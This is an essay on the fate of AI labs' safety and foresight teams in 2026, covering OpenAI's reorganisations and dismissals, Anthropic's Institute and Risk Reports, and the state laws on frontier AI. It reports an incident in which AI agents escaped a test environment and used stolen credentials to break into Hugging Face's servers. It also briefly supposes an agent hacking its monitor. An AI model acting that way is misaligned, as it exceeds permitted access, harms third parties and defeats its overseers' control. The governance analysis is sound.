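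OpenAI said it was integrating the team into its other research, but many of the people it might have integrated were already gone. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight employees known for their concern about AI safety who had recently left. It also looked at ten people who had contributed to the December 2023 announcement of the team's research grants, leaving out administrative and communications staff. Only three still worked at OpenAI five months later. (Not all ten need have belonged to Superalignment, so this is a rough measure of what became of the team.)

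AGI Readiness ended when Brundage resigned in October 2024. Both closures of 2024 seem to have happened because the unit lost its founding head, though older disputes may have led to the resignations. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time.

OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls the team the successor to Superalignment. This overstates the continuity, because seven people with that job could not have continued Superalignment's technical research.

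### OpenAI's reorganisations in 2026

In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment and named Achiam chief futurist. It also hired Scandinaro from Anthropic that month to lead Preparedness. By mid-August one of the two had left the company and the other had a different job.

The larger change came in July, when Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese in the new position of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had led safety systems since 2024 and whose responsibilities included the tests for dangerous capabilities, left the company. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* reported that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, also left in July. Achiam and Chloé Bakalar, the company's head of ethics, had left by the middle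 of August.

The Hugging Face incident also happened in July. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a site for sharing AI models, to find information they needed for a task. A foresight unit that studies cyberattacks and loss of control is meant to anticipate such events. None of the reports on the reorganisation shows whether Preparedness had warned of this one, so outsiders cannot tell whether the unit missed the danger or executives ignored a warning.

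In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). OpenAI gave the same denial to a second outlet, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

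The two sides describe almost the same arrangement but disagree about whether to call it a team. The work continues, and the staff seem to have stayed. TNW found no sign that anyone had lost a job, although Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* refers to "staff cuts". The unit's head moved to work on the implications of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their own successors. OpenAI's statement does not mention the budget or access to decisions.

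The three subjects in OpenAI's statement are the three risk categories that its Preparedness Framework tracks. Each listed danger therefore has someone responsible for it, but a danger that falls between two subjects may not. If an agent learns to hack the system that monitors it, the head of cybersecurity may treat this as a self-improvement problem, while the head of self-improvement treats it as an ordinary security flaw. A single team could also miss such a case, but its head could not assume that someone else was responsible for it.

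### Why OpenAI merged safety with research

Chen told staff that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". Critics say a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or stop a product. TNW counters, in OpenAI's defense, that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them.

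The merger puts one vice president, Glaese, in charge of both the research and the safety work that may slow it down. When two executives disagree about a launch, the dispute goes to someone above them and other people learn of it, but if one executive weighs speed against safety alone, the decision may leave no record. The merger also lets Glaese tell researchers to change a model at once, without negotiating with another department. Which effect is stronger depends on how she uses the position and what her superiors reward, neither of which is public.

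OpenAI's second reason for changing Preparedness was economy. It called the change part of a "streamlining process" before its planned public share offering, and Altman had asked staff to cut back on "side quests", according to a Financial Times report cited by Engadget. OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, and in November 2026 it broke up its robotics team. Chen took over robotics research, according to Ryan in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*. Business Insider counted twelve executive departures from OpenAI in 2026 by mid-August. One anonymous source told Axios that the departures were an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders.

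This makes it less likely that OpenAI set out to weaken safety in particular. A company that folds specialists of all kinds into general research would have done the same to a risk team without any hostility towards it. But unlike robotics engineers, people who assess a model's dangers need to be independent of the researchers they join, because they may have to tell those researchers to stop.

OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, after the merger, so the new structure can produce restraint. As TNW points out, the company did not say who made that decision. The restriction also came within weeks of a public embarrassment, when executives had strong reason to be careful. A better test would be how the company responds to an unwelcome finding shortly before an important launch, in a year without such an embarrassment.

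David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major releases, resigned in early October 2026. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being careful enough and needed safeguards closer to those of aviation or nuclear power. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company was continuing to strengthen its safety practices. This is one person's account, although Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of how test findings reached the people who release models.

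### More safety work after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's own *Research acceleration* (2026), however, reports that documented working weeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026. (Alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.) No other major research area had a larger increase in absolute terms. The growth came from new staff and from researchers who switched to this work, and it accelerated after the Hugging Face incident.

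The incident thus moved more people into safety work while OpenAI was dispersing, or at least rearranging, its foresight team. Both could happen because people who investigate a break-in and repair the damage can also count as safety staff. The 77% figure does not show how many of those weeks went into forecasting or threat models. OpenAI also classified the work itself, in a year when the boundary between its safety and research teams moved. September was too soon after the incident to tell whether the attention will last.

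### The dismissal of three researchers

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had played a large part in investigating the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026).

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the independent nonprofit it brought in to examine the incident. He wrote that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR. Nobody told him what he had said or done wrong or put anything in writing. He believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had been warning for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor AI agents' reasoning.

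Balesni said that the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models open to monitoring. In a letter sent to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee on 8 October, the three researchers wrote that he had removed sensitive details before sharing any material. They also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak and work in ways that had been normal a week earlier.

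OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns and said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising them. They also said that OpenAI was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

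The accounts conflict mainly over motive. The researchers acknowledge that they shared material with outsiders, which was part of their work. OpenAI has not said which information they mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares and the researchers have careers to protect, so both have reasons to present themselves favourably. The public record does not settle the matter, and both accounts could be partly true. Staff may have broken a rule, and the company may have enforced it more strictly because those staff were inconvenient.

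Colleagues cannot see OpenAI's evidence, so they have to act without knowing whether the dismissals were justified. For a forecaster who needs to compare notes with an outside laboratory, the safest course is to share less, which makes the foresight work worse even if every dismissal was justified. A laboratory could limit the damage with a written list of what staff may share, with whom and after whose approval. The three researchers asked for well-defined internal procedures. With such a list, the company could also name the rule an employee had broken without revealing the confidential information.

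The case resembles the dismissals of April 2024, when OpenAI also cited alleged leaks by staff. Two episodes in two and a half years do not show that the company uses leaks as a pretext, since an AI laboratory has real secrets and the staff who test its newest models know many of them.

### Madry's return

On 19 October Aleksander Madry announced that he was returning to OpenAI. He had led Preparedness from 2023 until mid-2024, when the company moved him to research on how models reason. He left in May 2026 to work on AI's uses in the economy. He wrote in his announcement that AI progress had since entered a different regime and that safety now had to be a central priority.

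Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked Madry to return. According to La Nación's *“Prioridad central”: un exjefe de Seguridad de OpenAI vuelve a la compañía* (2026), the two would study the pace and implications of AI progress and how these should shape the strategy of OpenAI and the wider industry. Altman publicly thanked Madry for accepting. Neither Pachocki's post nor Madry's mentioned a formal title for Madry (Infobae, 2026).

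This is clearly foresight work, and two of the company's most powerful people are paying attention to it. It is not yet a foresight unit, because it has no named group and none of the announcements mentions a written mandate. Madry's position resembles the start of the life cycle, when a worried executive finds a trusted person and nobody asks for details. Scandinaro's work on self-improving AI seems to have a similar basis.

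The chief futurist post shows how little protection such an arrangement gives. One man did the work, and he had left within about six months. If Madry's studies prove useful, he could ask for a small staff and a fixed date in the planning calendar while he is still in favour. Asking would probably be harder in a year, once Pachocki and Altman have other worries.

### The Anthropic Institute

Anthropic, by contrast, combined three research teams into the Anthropic Institute in March 2026. The Frontier Red Team tests the limits of what models can do, Societal Impacts studies how people use AI, and Economic Research studies AI's effects on jobs and the wider economy. The Institute began with about 30 people, and Anthropic planned new work on forecasting AI progress and on how powerful AI will interact with the legal system.

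Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, leads the Institute as the company's head of public benefit. Its first hires included several well-known outsiders, such as Matt Botvinick, a former research director at Google DeepMind, and the economist Anton Korinek, who is on leave from the University of Virginia. Clark said he had "no concerns" about research funding, according to The Decoder, citing The Verge, even though Anthropic was then suing 17 US federal agencies over its classification as a supply chain risk. His remark is weak evidence about the budget because the head of a new unit could hardly say anything else on launch day.

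In May Anthropic (2026) published a research agenda for the Institute, developed with the company's trust and staff from across the company. One of its questions is how to hold a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid progress in which AI systems improve themselves. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the idea as a tabletop exercise that would test the decisions of laboratory leaders, boards and governments. The agenda includes the drill only as a research question. Holding one could tie the Institute to decisions more closely than its published research does, provided that Anthropic's own executives take part and have to change something afterwards.

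The Institute's teams appeared intact in November 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* still described that team's job as testing current capabilities and anticipating what comes next. The team's recent publications included a study of how advanced hacking abilities spread to other companies' models. Anthropic's *Economics* listed the Institute's published scenarios for the future of the economy. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*, the third team's findings lead to new tests and to changes in how Claude, the company's AI model, behaves.

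These pages show that the name and tasks have continued. They give less information about staff and don't show whether anyone consults the Institute before a model release. The scenarios are foresight work, but they concern the economy, so they don't show what became of the planned forecasts of AI progress. In June, Anthropic pledged $200 million for research on AI's economic impact, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026). However, most of that money could go to outsiders, and the pledge doesn't guarantee the Institute's own budget.

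After its own incidents in 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy, five times as many people as the Institute started with. The comparison is a little unfair, because closing a security hole takes engineers and a forecaster can't help. The move still fits the tendency for incidents to bring resources to the people who repair the damage.

The Institute has not yet lost its sponsor. Clark was still new in the post when it launched, and Anthropic has kept the same chief executive. Pressure from investors may test the Institute first. Anthropic's *Announcements* records that the company began its roadshow, the investor presentations that precede a public share sale, on 10 November 2026. OpenAI was also preparing for a share sale when it described its reorganisation as streamlining. Investors looking for savings may ask what 30 researchers contribute to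 revenue, and the Institute could answer only partly from its published work.

If Anthropic closes the Institute, the three older teams could go back to working separately. Each had a task before Clark's new role existed, and the Frontier Red Team runs tests that other parts of the company can use. The forecasting work is more at risk because it did not belong to an earlier team.

### Google DeepMind after Hassabis

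Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and had led it since 2010, gave up daily leadership on 5 August 2026. He became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The change followed model delays and a series of prominent departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026).

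It is unclear how this affected forward-looking safety work. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) contains two memos explaining the changes to staff, and neither mentions a safety team. Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities include Google's Gemini model development, frontier research and the Gemini app teams, so people who study the risks of future models presumably answer to him now, directly or through others. Both memos are short, so the omission is not evidence that anyone closed or cut a team, but Pichai did reassure people about other matters and not about safety staff.

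Hassabis says he wants time for the big picture and for helping to shape what comes next. A foresight unit could gain because the laboratory's best-known leader now has more time for its questions, but it could also lose because he has handed over the daily decisions about models. He can still advise Kavukcuoglu, but a sponsor who can approve the unit's staff or postpone a release is more useful to it. The unit would do well to approach Kavukcuoglu directly and keep Hassabis as a second supporter.

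Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026) reported that Google disbanded the team behind AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shortly before the change of leadership at DeepMind. The work had earned a Nobel Prize, and Hassabis had belonged to the team. Google reassigned some of its members, and others left. AlphaFold was not a foresight project, and the team may simply have finished its main job, but the case suggests that past success does not guarantee continued support. A foresight unit is also unlikely to have an early result as impressive or a sponsor as well placed.

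### Did early results or founders help?

Microsoft and Meta closed similar teams before OpenAI did, though neither team was strictly a foresight unit. In March 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers think about possible harms, but it kept a central office that set the rules for responsible AI. In November of that year Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to work on generative AI. Both companies said the work would continue elsewhere, much as OpenAI did later.

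The OpenAI cases do not clearly show that early results prolong a unit's life. Superalignment published a result and lasted ten months, while Mission Alignment had no comparable success and lasted about 16 months. Preparedness had its framework by December 2023 and went on for at least 31 months, or longer if OpenAI is right that it still exists. The comparison also depends on whether the framework counts as a result, since writing it was the team's job and nobody had yet shown that it changed a decision. If it doesn't count, Superalignment is the only one of these units with an early result, and it closed within a year.

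Even if the units with early results had lasted longest, that would have been only weak evidence that early results help a unit survive. Four of the five cases have known starting dates, and two of those four had an early result. If early results made no difference, those two would still be the longest-lived pair one time in six, because there are six ways to choose two cases out of four.

Unlike the other units, Preparedness made something OpenAI needed for each release, which may matter more, because the company's framework required someone to test every advanced model and judge its risk level. That would explain why the team continued after Madry moved away in 2024, whereas Superalignment and AGI Readiness ended when their heads left, and why the task continued in 2026 while the company and a newspaper argued about the name. But one long-lived unit isn't enough to establish the cause,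 and Preparedness also dealt with the dangers governments asked about most, which would have made it awkward to close under any rules.

Whether a founder's involvement helps a unit last is no easier to judge. OpenAI's founders still run the company, so every unit there ultimately reported to one. Unlike the other units, Superalignment and the Anthropic Institute each had a founder leading them directly. Superalignment closed after ten months. The Institute was still operating in November 2026, when it was eight months old, but Superalignment was also still operating at that age.

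A founder who leads a unit is often also its sponsor. Suppose instead that the head and the sponsor are two people, each with an independent 15% chance of leaving in a given year. The unit loses at least one of them in about 28% of years (1 − 0.85²), but both in only about 2% (0.15²). If one founder does both jobs, departures are less frequent, at 15% of years, but each one removes both the head and the sponsor. Superalignment came close to this when it lost Sutskever. Clark could reduce the same risk at the Institute by handing its daily leadership to a colleague while he continues to defend its budget.

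## Commitments that a new leader cannot easily cancel

A foresight unit is safer if it owes some of its work to people the chief executive does not control. These external commitments are duties to a legislature, regulator, court, board or the public that an executive cannot drop unnoticed or without consequences.

Suppose a law requires a laboratory to publish a forecast of dangerous capabilities every quarter. A new chief executive may want to close the unit that writes the forecasts, but the next one is still due on 1 April, and the unit's staff are the obvious people to write it. If the forecast doesn't appear, the regulator and journalists can see that it is missing. OpenAI's promise of computing power for Superalignment set no such dates, so nobody could have proved a breach for four years.

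A written deadline can expose even a trivial lapse, but the company that set it may still be free to change it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally called for model evaluations every three months. According to Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (2026), the company disclosed in October 2024 that it had finished its latest round three days late. It also extended the interval to six months, saying this would avoid rushed tests.

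### What it costs to drop a commitment

An executive who no longer believes in a commitment will tend to keep it if breaking it would cost more. Suppose breaking a public promise would cost a laboratory $20 million in lost customers and recruits. If a unit costs $5 million a year, closing it would take four years to save that much, so the promise gives the unit some protection. But the same promise won't make the laboratory delay a model if the delay would cost $500 million.

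Foresight takes few resources compared with the actions it may recommend. A fairly weak commitment can therefore keep a unit producing reports without requiring anyone to act on them, which would leave the unit in the same position as Laboratory B's Horizon.

The table ranks five forms of commitment, from the cheapest to drop to the most expensive.

| Form | Who would notice | How an executive gets out of it | Main weakness |
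| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public promise | Staff and journalists | Silence, or a new announcement | Vague wording |
| Published policy | Anyone who compares versions | A revised version | The company writes and judges it |
| Board committee | Directors | A vote of the board | Directors depend on managers for information |
| Contract with an outside assessor | The assessor | Notice, or waiting until it expires | The assessor may want a renewal |
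| Statute | Regulators and courts | A change in the law, or a breach and its penalties | The duty may be narrow |

This ranking is a judgement and has exceptions. A contract that either side can end with a month's notice is weaker than a board committee that a state attorney general oversees. A statute does not guarantee funding either, since Congress defunded the Office of Technology Assessment without repealing the law that created it. A company has less freedom than Congress had, because it cannot decide whether the law will apply next year.

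### Four sets of legal duties

The most demanding text on foresight is voluntary. It is the safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how developers of the most advanced models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Companies that reject the code must show by other means that they comply with the Act (EU Artificial Intelligence Act, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

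A company that signs the safety chapter must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. If it gives a 60% probability that this will happen by the end of next year, someone can later score the forecast.

Signatories must also make specific people responsible for managing the risks, for monitoring them and for checking that the risk management works. The company's leaders must check whether those people have suitable staff, money, information and computing power, which Superalignment lacked. But the code sets no minimum, so a company could claim that two specialists are enough, and the regulator would have to show otherwise.

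Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also send the state a summary, normally every quarter, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The framework must explain how the company assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but the law does not require the company to forecast when such a model will arrive.

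New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). As amended, it closely resembles California's law. Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as using the same core template. All three states require developers to follow the frameworks they publish, according to DLA Piper (2026).

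Illinois adds an annual independent third-party audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives the audit's start date as 1 January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes independent verification as the main advance on earlier rules, which rely on documents that developers write themselves.

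| Law or code | Task | Document | Staffed function | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU code | Assess risks and estimate when models will reach higher risk levels | Framework and model reports | Assigned responsibilities with suitable resources, no minimum | August 2025; enforcement of the AI Act from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Assess catastrophic risks | Framework, reports on new models, summaries to the state | None specified | January 2026 |
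| New York RAISE Act | Assess catastrophic risks | Largely the same as California | None specified | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Assess catastrophic risks and undergo an annual audit | Largely the same, plus audit results | None specified | January 2027; audits from January 2028 |

### How little staff the law requires

None of the four requires a foresight unit. Suppose a new chief executive replaces a ten-person unit costing $5 million a year with two compliance officers costing $600,000. The officers update last year's framework, collect test results from the research teams and send the summaries on time. The company saves $4.4 million a year and probably breaks no American law. It still does the required work and produces the documents, but nobody looks for dangers that last year's framework left out, and the officers may never meet the people who approve models.

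The fines do little to change this calculation. Illinois can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, and California can fine it up to $1 million per violation. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. In the American states, bad publicity and a dispute with an attorney general probably deter companies more than the fines do.

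A foresight unit can benefit more from these laws by having its work written into the framework. If the published text says the unit presents a quarterly forecast to the executives who approve models, the company has to hold that presentation until it formally amends the text. In Illinois, an auditor could ask for the dates and the attendance list. The audit would make it hard to cancel the meeting quietly, though it would not show whether the forecasts were good or whether the executives listened.

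Executives can anticipate this and keep the legally binding document vague. Anthropic maintains a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that this keeps the main policy focused on the most important measures, which is a reasonable motive. As a side effect, the company's more ambitious plans are in a document that the state laws may not cover.

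### OpenAI's board committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began in May 2024 with chief executive Sam Altman as a member. He left the committee that September, when it became independent under a new chair, Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

The committee gained outside protection in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI made safety commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware so that they would not oppose the plan. Under these commitments, the committee would belong to the board of the nonprofit foundation that controls the business, and its chair would not be a director of the business itself. The committee could require safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own thresholds permitted it.

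A new chief executive could not remove those powers alone and would have to answer to two state officials for trying. This makes the arrangement stronger than an ordinary board committee.

However, the undertakings protect the committee but not the specialists whose findings it needs. OpenAI reorganized its Preparedness team in July 2026 while the committee stayed in place. To learn that a model is dangerous, the committee probably still depends on staff who report to executives. The bank studies are a reason to ask how often such a committee meets, but it would be at least as useful to know whether the head of a foresight unit can speak to its members without a manager present.

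When the three dismissed safety researchers wrote to this committee in October, the public reply came from OpenAI's research leaders. The committee may have acted in private, but outsiders have no evidence that it answered independently.

### Anthropic's trust and Risk Reports

Anthropic's counterpart is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, they gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the company's directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change this without the trustees' consent. The first five trustees included the heads of the RAND Corporation and the Clinton Health Access Initiative. A commenter in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, a 2023 LessWrong discussion, objected that the trustees came from a single philanthropic network.

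The trust's role in risk decisions grew in April 2026. It can now request an outside review of Anthropic's risk assessments, the reviewers need its approval, and the company must brief it regularly. The trustees can object to changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy but cannot block them. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose the changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

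Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires such companies to report to their shareholders at least every two years on how they have promoted their public purpose. This report gives a foresight unit little protection, because the company chooses the standards for measuring itself and need not include any forecasts.

The Risk Reports that Anthropic introduced in February 2026 need much more specialist work. The company has promised one every three to six months. Each must describe the specific ways Anthropic's models could cause catastrophic harm, the evidence about what the models can do, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and must explain why the benefits justify the risks. The reports also cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. Internal experts draft each report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it.

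Anthropic also promises to show each full report to at least 200 employees, who can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. They can check what the company publishes against what they see at work. Until July 2026, the policy promised the full text to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic justified the change by citing the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. Most staff still receive a lightly redacted version.

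Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, just inside the six-month limit. The report is 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from "very low" to "low" for models acting against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. It also disclosed that for eleven months the filters that block help with biological weapons had not covered its contractors' conversations with its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes this as the most serious finding in the report.

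In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he had doubted the reports would be worth much, but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed alarming things it did not have to. The disclosures suggest that capable people with access to bad news worked on the report, but they don't show that it changed a decision. Two reports within six months are also a short record.

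The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include making sure the work has sufficient resources. The role is closer to a staffed function than anything in the three state laws, though it guarantees only one post. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the research organisation GovAI suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. Such a minimum would protect a foresight unit more directly than another report would.

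### Goals that the company grades itself

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company does not regard them as hard commitments, but it promises to report whether it met them and not to lower a goal merely because it fell short.

By early April 2026 Anthropic had met two of the goals, which were to launch research projects on unconventional ways to secure its models and to write an internal report on data retention. A company can meet goals like these just by starting something or finishing a document. A third, more demanding goal was for Anthropic's own staff to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programme for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists this as completed on 6 October 2026, almost three months before the target date. The company set the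 goal and judged the result, so the early finish could mean either good progress or an easy test.

The Roadmap's value to a foresight unit depends on whether one of its goals specifically includes the unit's work. A goal such as "publish scored forecasts of cyber capabilities twice a year" would help the unit justify its need for staff time. If the goal were only to improve safeguards, leaders might move the same people to engineering.

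### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Public promises are the easiest commitments to drop, but carrying these out would require contracts. On 9 October, four weeks after the pledge, OpenAI said it was still completing contracts with outside safety assessors. The dispute over the three dismissals shows why an evaluator needs written rights to information.

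Before the pledge, METR had already reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that the reviewers saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. This access was substantial but limited to one part of one report. An embedded evaluator would presumably follow the work as it happens and could notice when a foresight unit stops attending the meetings where executives approve models.

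Whether a contract with an evaluator survives a change of leader depends mostly on its length and on who can end it. A new chief executive can drop an evaluator on a one-year contract by not renewing it. A three-year contract that only the board can cancel, and that lets the evaluator disclose a cancellation publicly, would make an early exit conspicuous. An evaluator that depends on fees from two or three laboratories may also soften its criticism to keep their business. Anthropic's policy is meant to address this by excluding reviewers whose success depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies.

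The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is wider and weaker. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), but no court can enforce it. A later president could drop it as easily as Trump dropped Biden's AI policy.

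The accord could still matter if the companies carry it out by creating board committees and signing contracts with auditors. Those are harder to drop than the accord itself and could remain in place after people forget it.

### The end of Anthropic's pause pledge

A company can drop a pledge by revising its own published policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. This implied a pause if the safeguards were not ready, but Version 3.0 dropped the pledge.

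The company kept its existing safeguards and a narrower promise. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, but only while it believes it still has that lead. It can also choose to pause in other circumstances.

Anthropic argues in the revised policy that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to less careful rivals. In its announcement (2026), Anthropic gave other reasons. Models had passed the quick checks on biological knowledge, but the tests left it unclear whether those models were dangerous. The American government had moved slowly on AI safety, and some of the security that the old policy implied might be impossible without government help.

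Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, adds a reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop. He describes enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think the company made unreasonable judgements. A foresight unit whose findings can force a company to stop has great formal power, but everyone around it has a reason to want a particular answer.

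Critics reply that the pledge was meant precisely for times when keeping it would hurt. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter argued that a company has not committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Others said people had relied on the pledge, even in choosing careers. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, found almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, since Anthropic itself decides what counts as a good argument that a model is safe.

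The old pledge was also less firm than many people thought. It had an escape clause that applied if rivals pressed ahead without similar safeguards, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. Williams and Freund had already doubted that the company would pause, but they still consider the pledge's loss important because breaking it openly would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps led regulators to intervene.

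### Whether flexible promises last longer

Karnofsky argues that a promise changes behaviour most when its goal is ambitious but achievable. His best example is Anthropic's effort to stop users from tricking its models into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The work needed busy people in many departments, and he believes the published policy made them cooperate. Once Anthropic had published a report on these safeguards, staff who wanted to loosen one often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. The much harder requirements for future models seemed too remote to create much urgency.

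A promise to pause may reduce risk less than modest safeguards if the company is unlikely to keep it. In an invented example, a pause would remove 30% of a risk, but the company has only a 5% chance of keeping its promise. The promise then removes 1.5% of the risk on average (0.30 × 0.05). Modest safeguards that would remove 4% of the risk if completed, and have a 70% chance of completion, remove 2.8% on average (0.04 × 0.70). The promise is better only if the company has more than about a 9% chance of keeping it (0.028 / 0.30).

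Nobody knows the true probability. Karnofsky does not believe that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra in August 2026 show that a company may hold back some work under its own rules, but OpenAI began releasing the model within four weeks. Karnofsky also has a personal interest, since he works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, though that doesn't make his argument wrong. He is open about the weakness of the new approach. Nothing in the policy requires the Risk Reports or the Roadmap to be good, and he relies on outsiders to compare what different companies publish.

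If a foresight unit's finding can stop a $500 million launch, executives will press the unit to change it, whereas a finding that only has to appear in a report can be honest but ignored. Anthropic's current policy contains a possible middle course. When the company justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its rivals would create the same danger anyway, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report. A rule like this requires only some time and an uncomfortable meeting, so executives can tolerate an unwelcome finding, and it puts the finding in front of people whom the chief executive cannot overrule.
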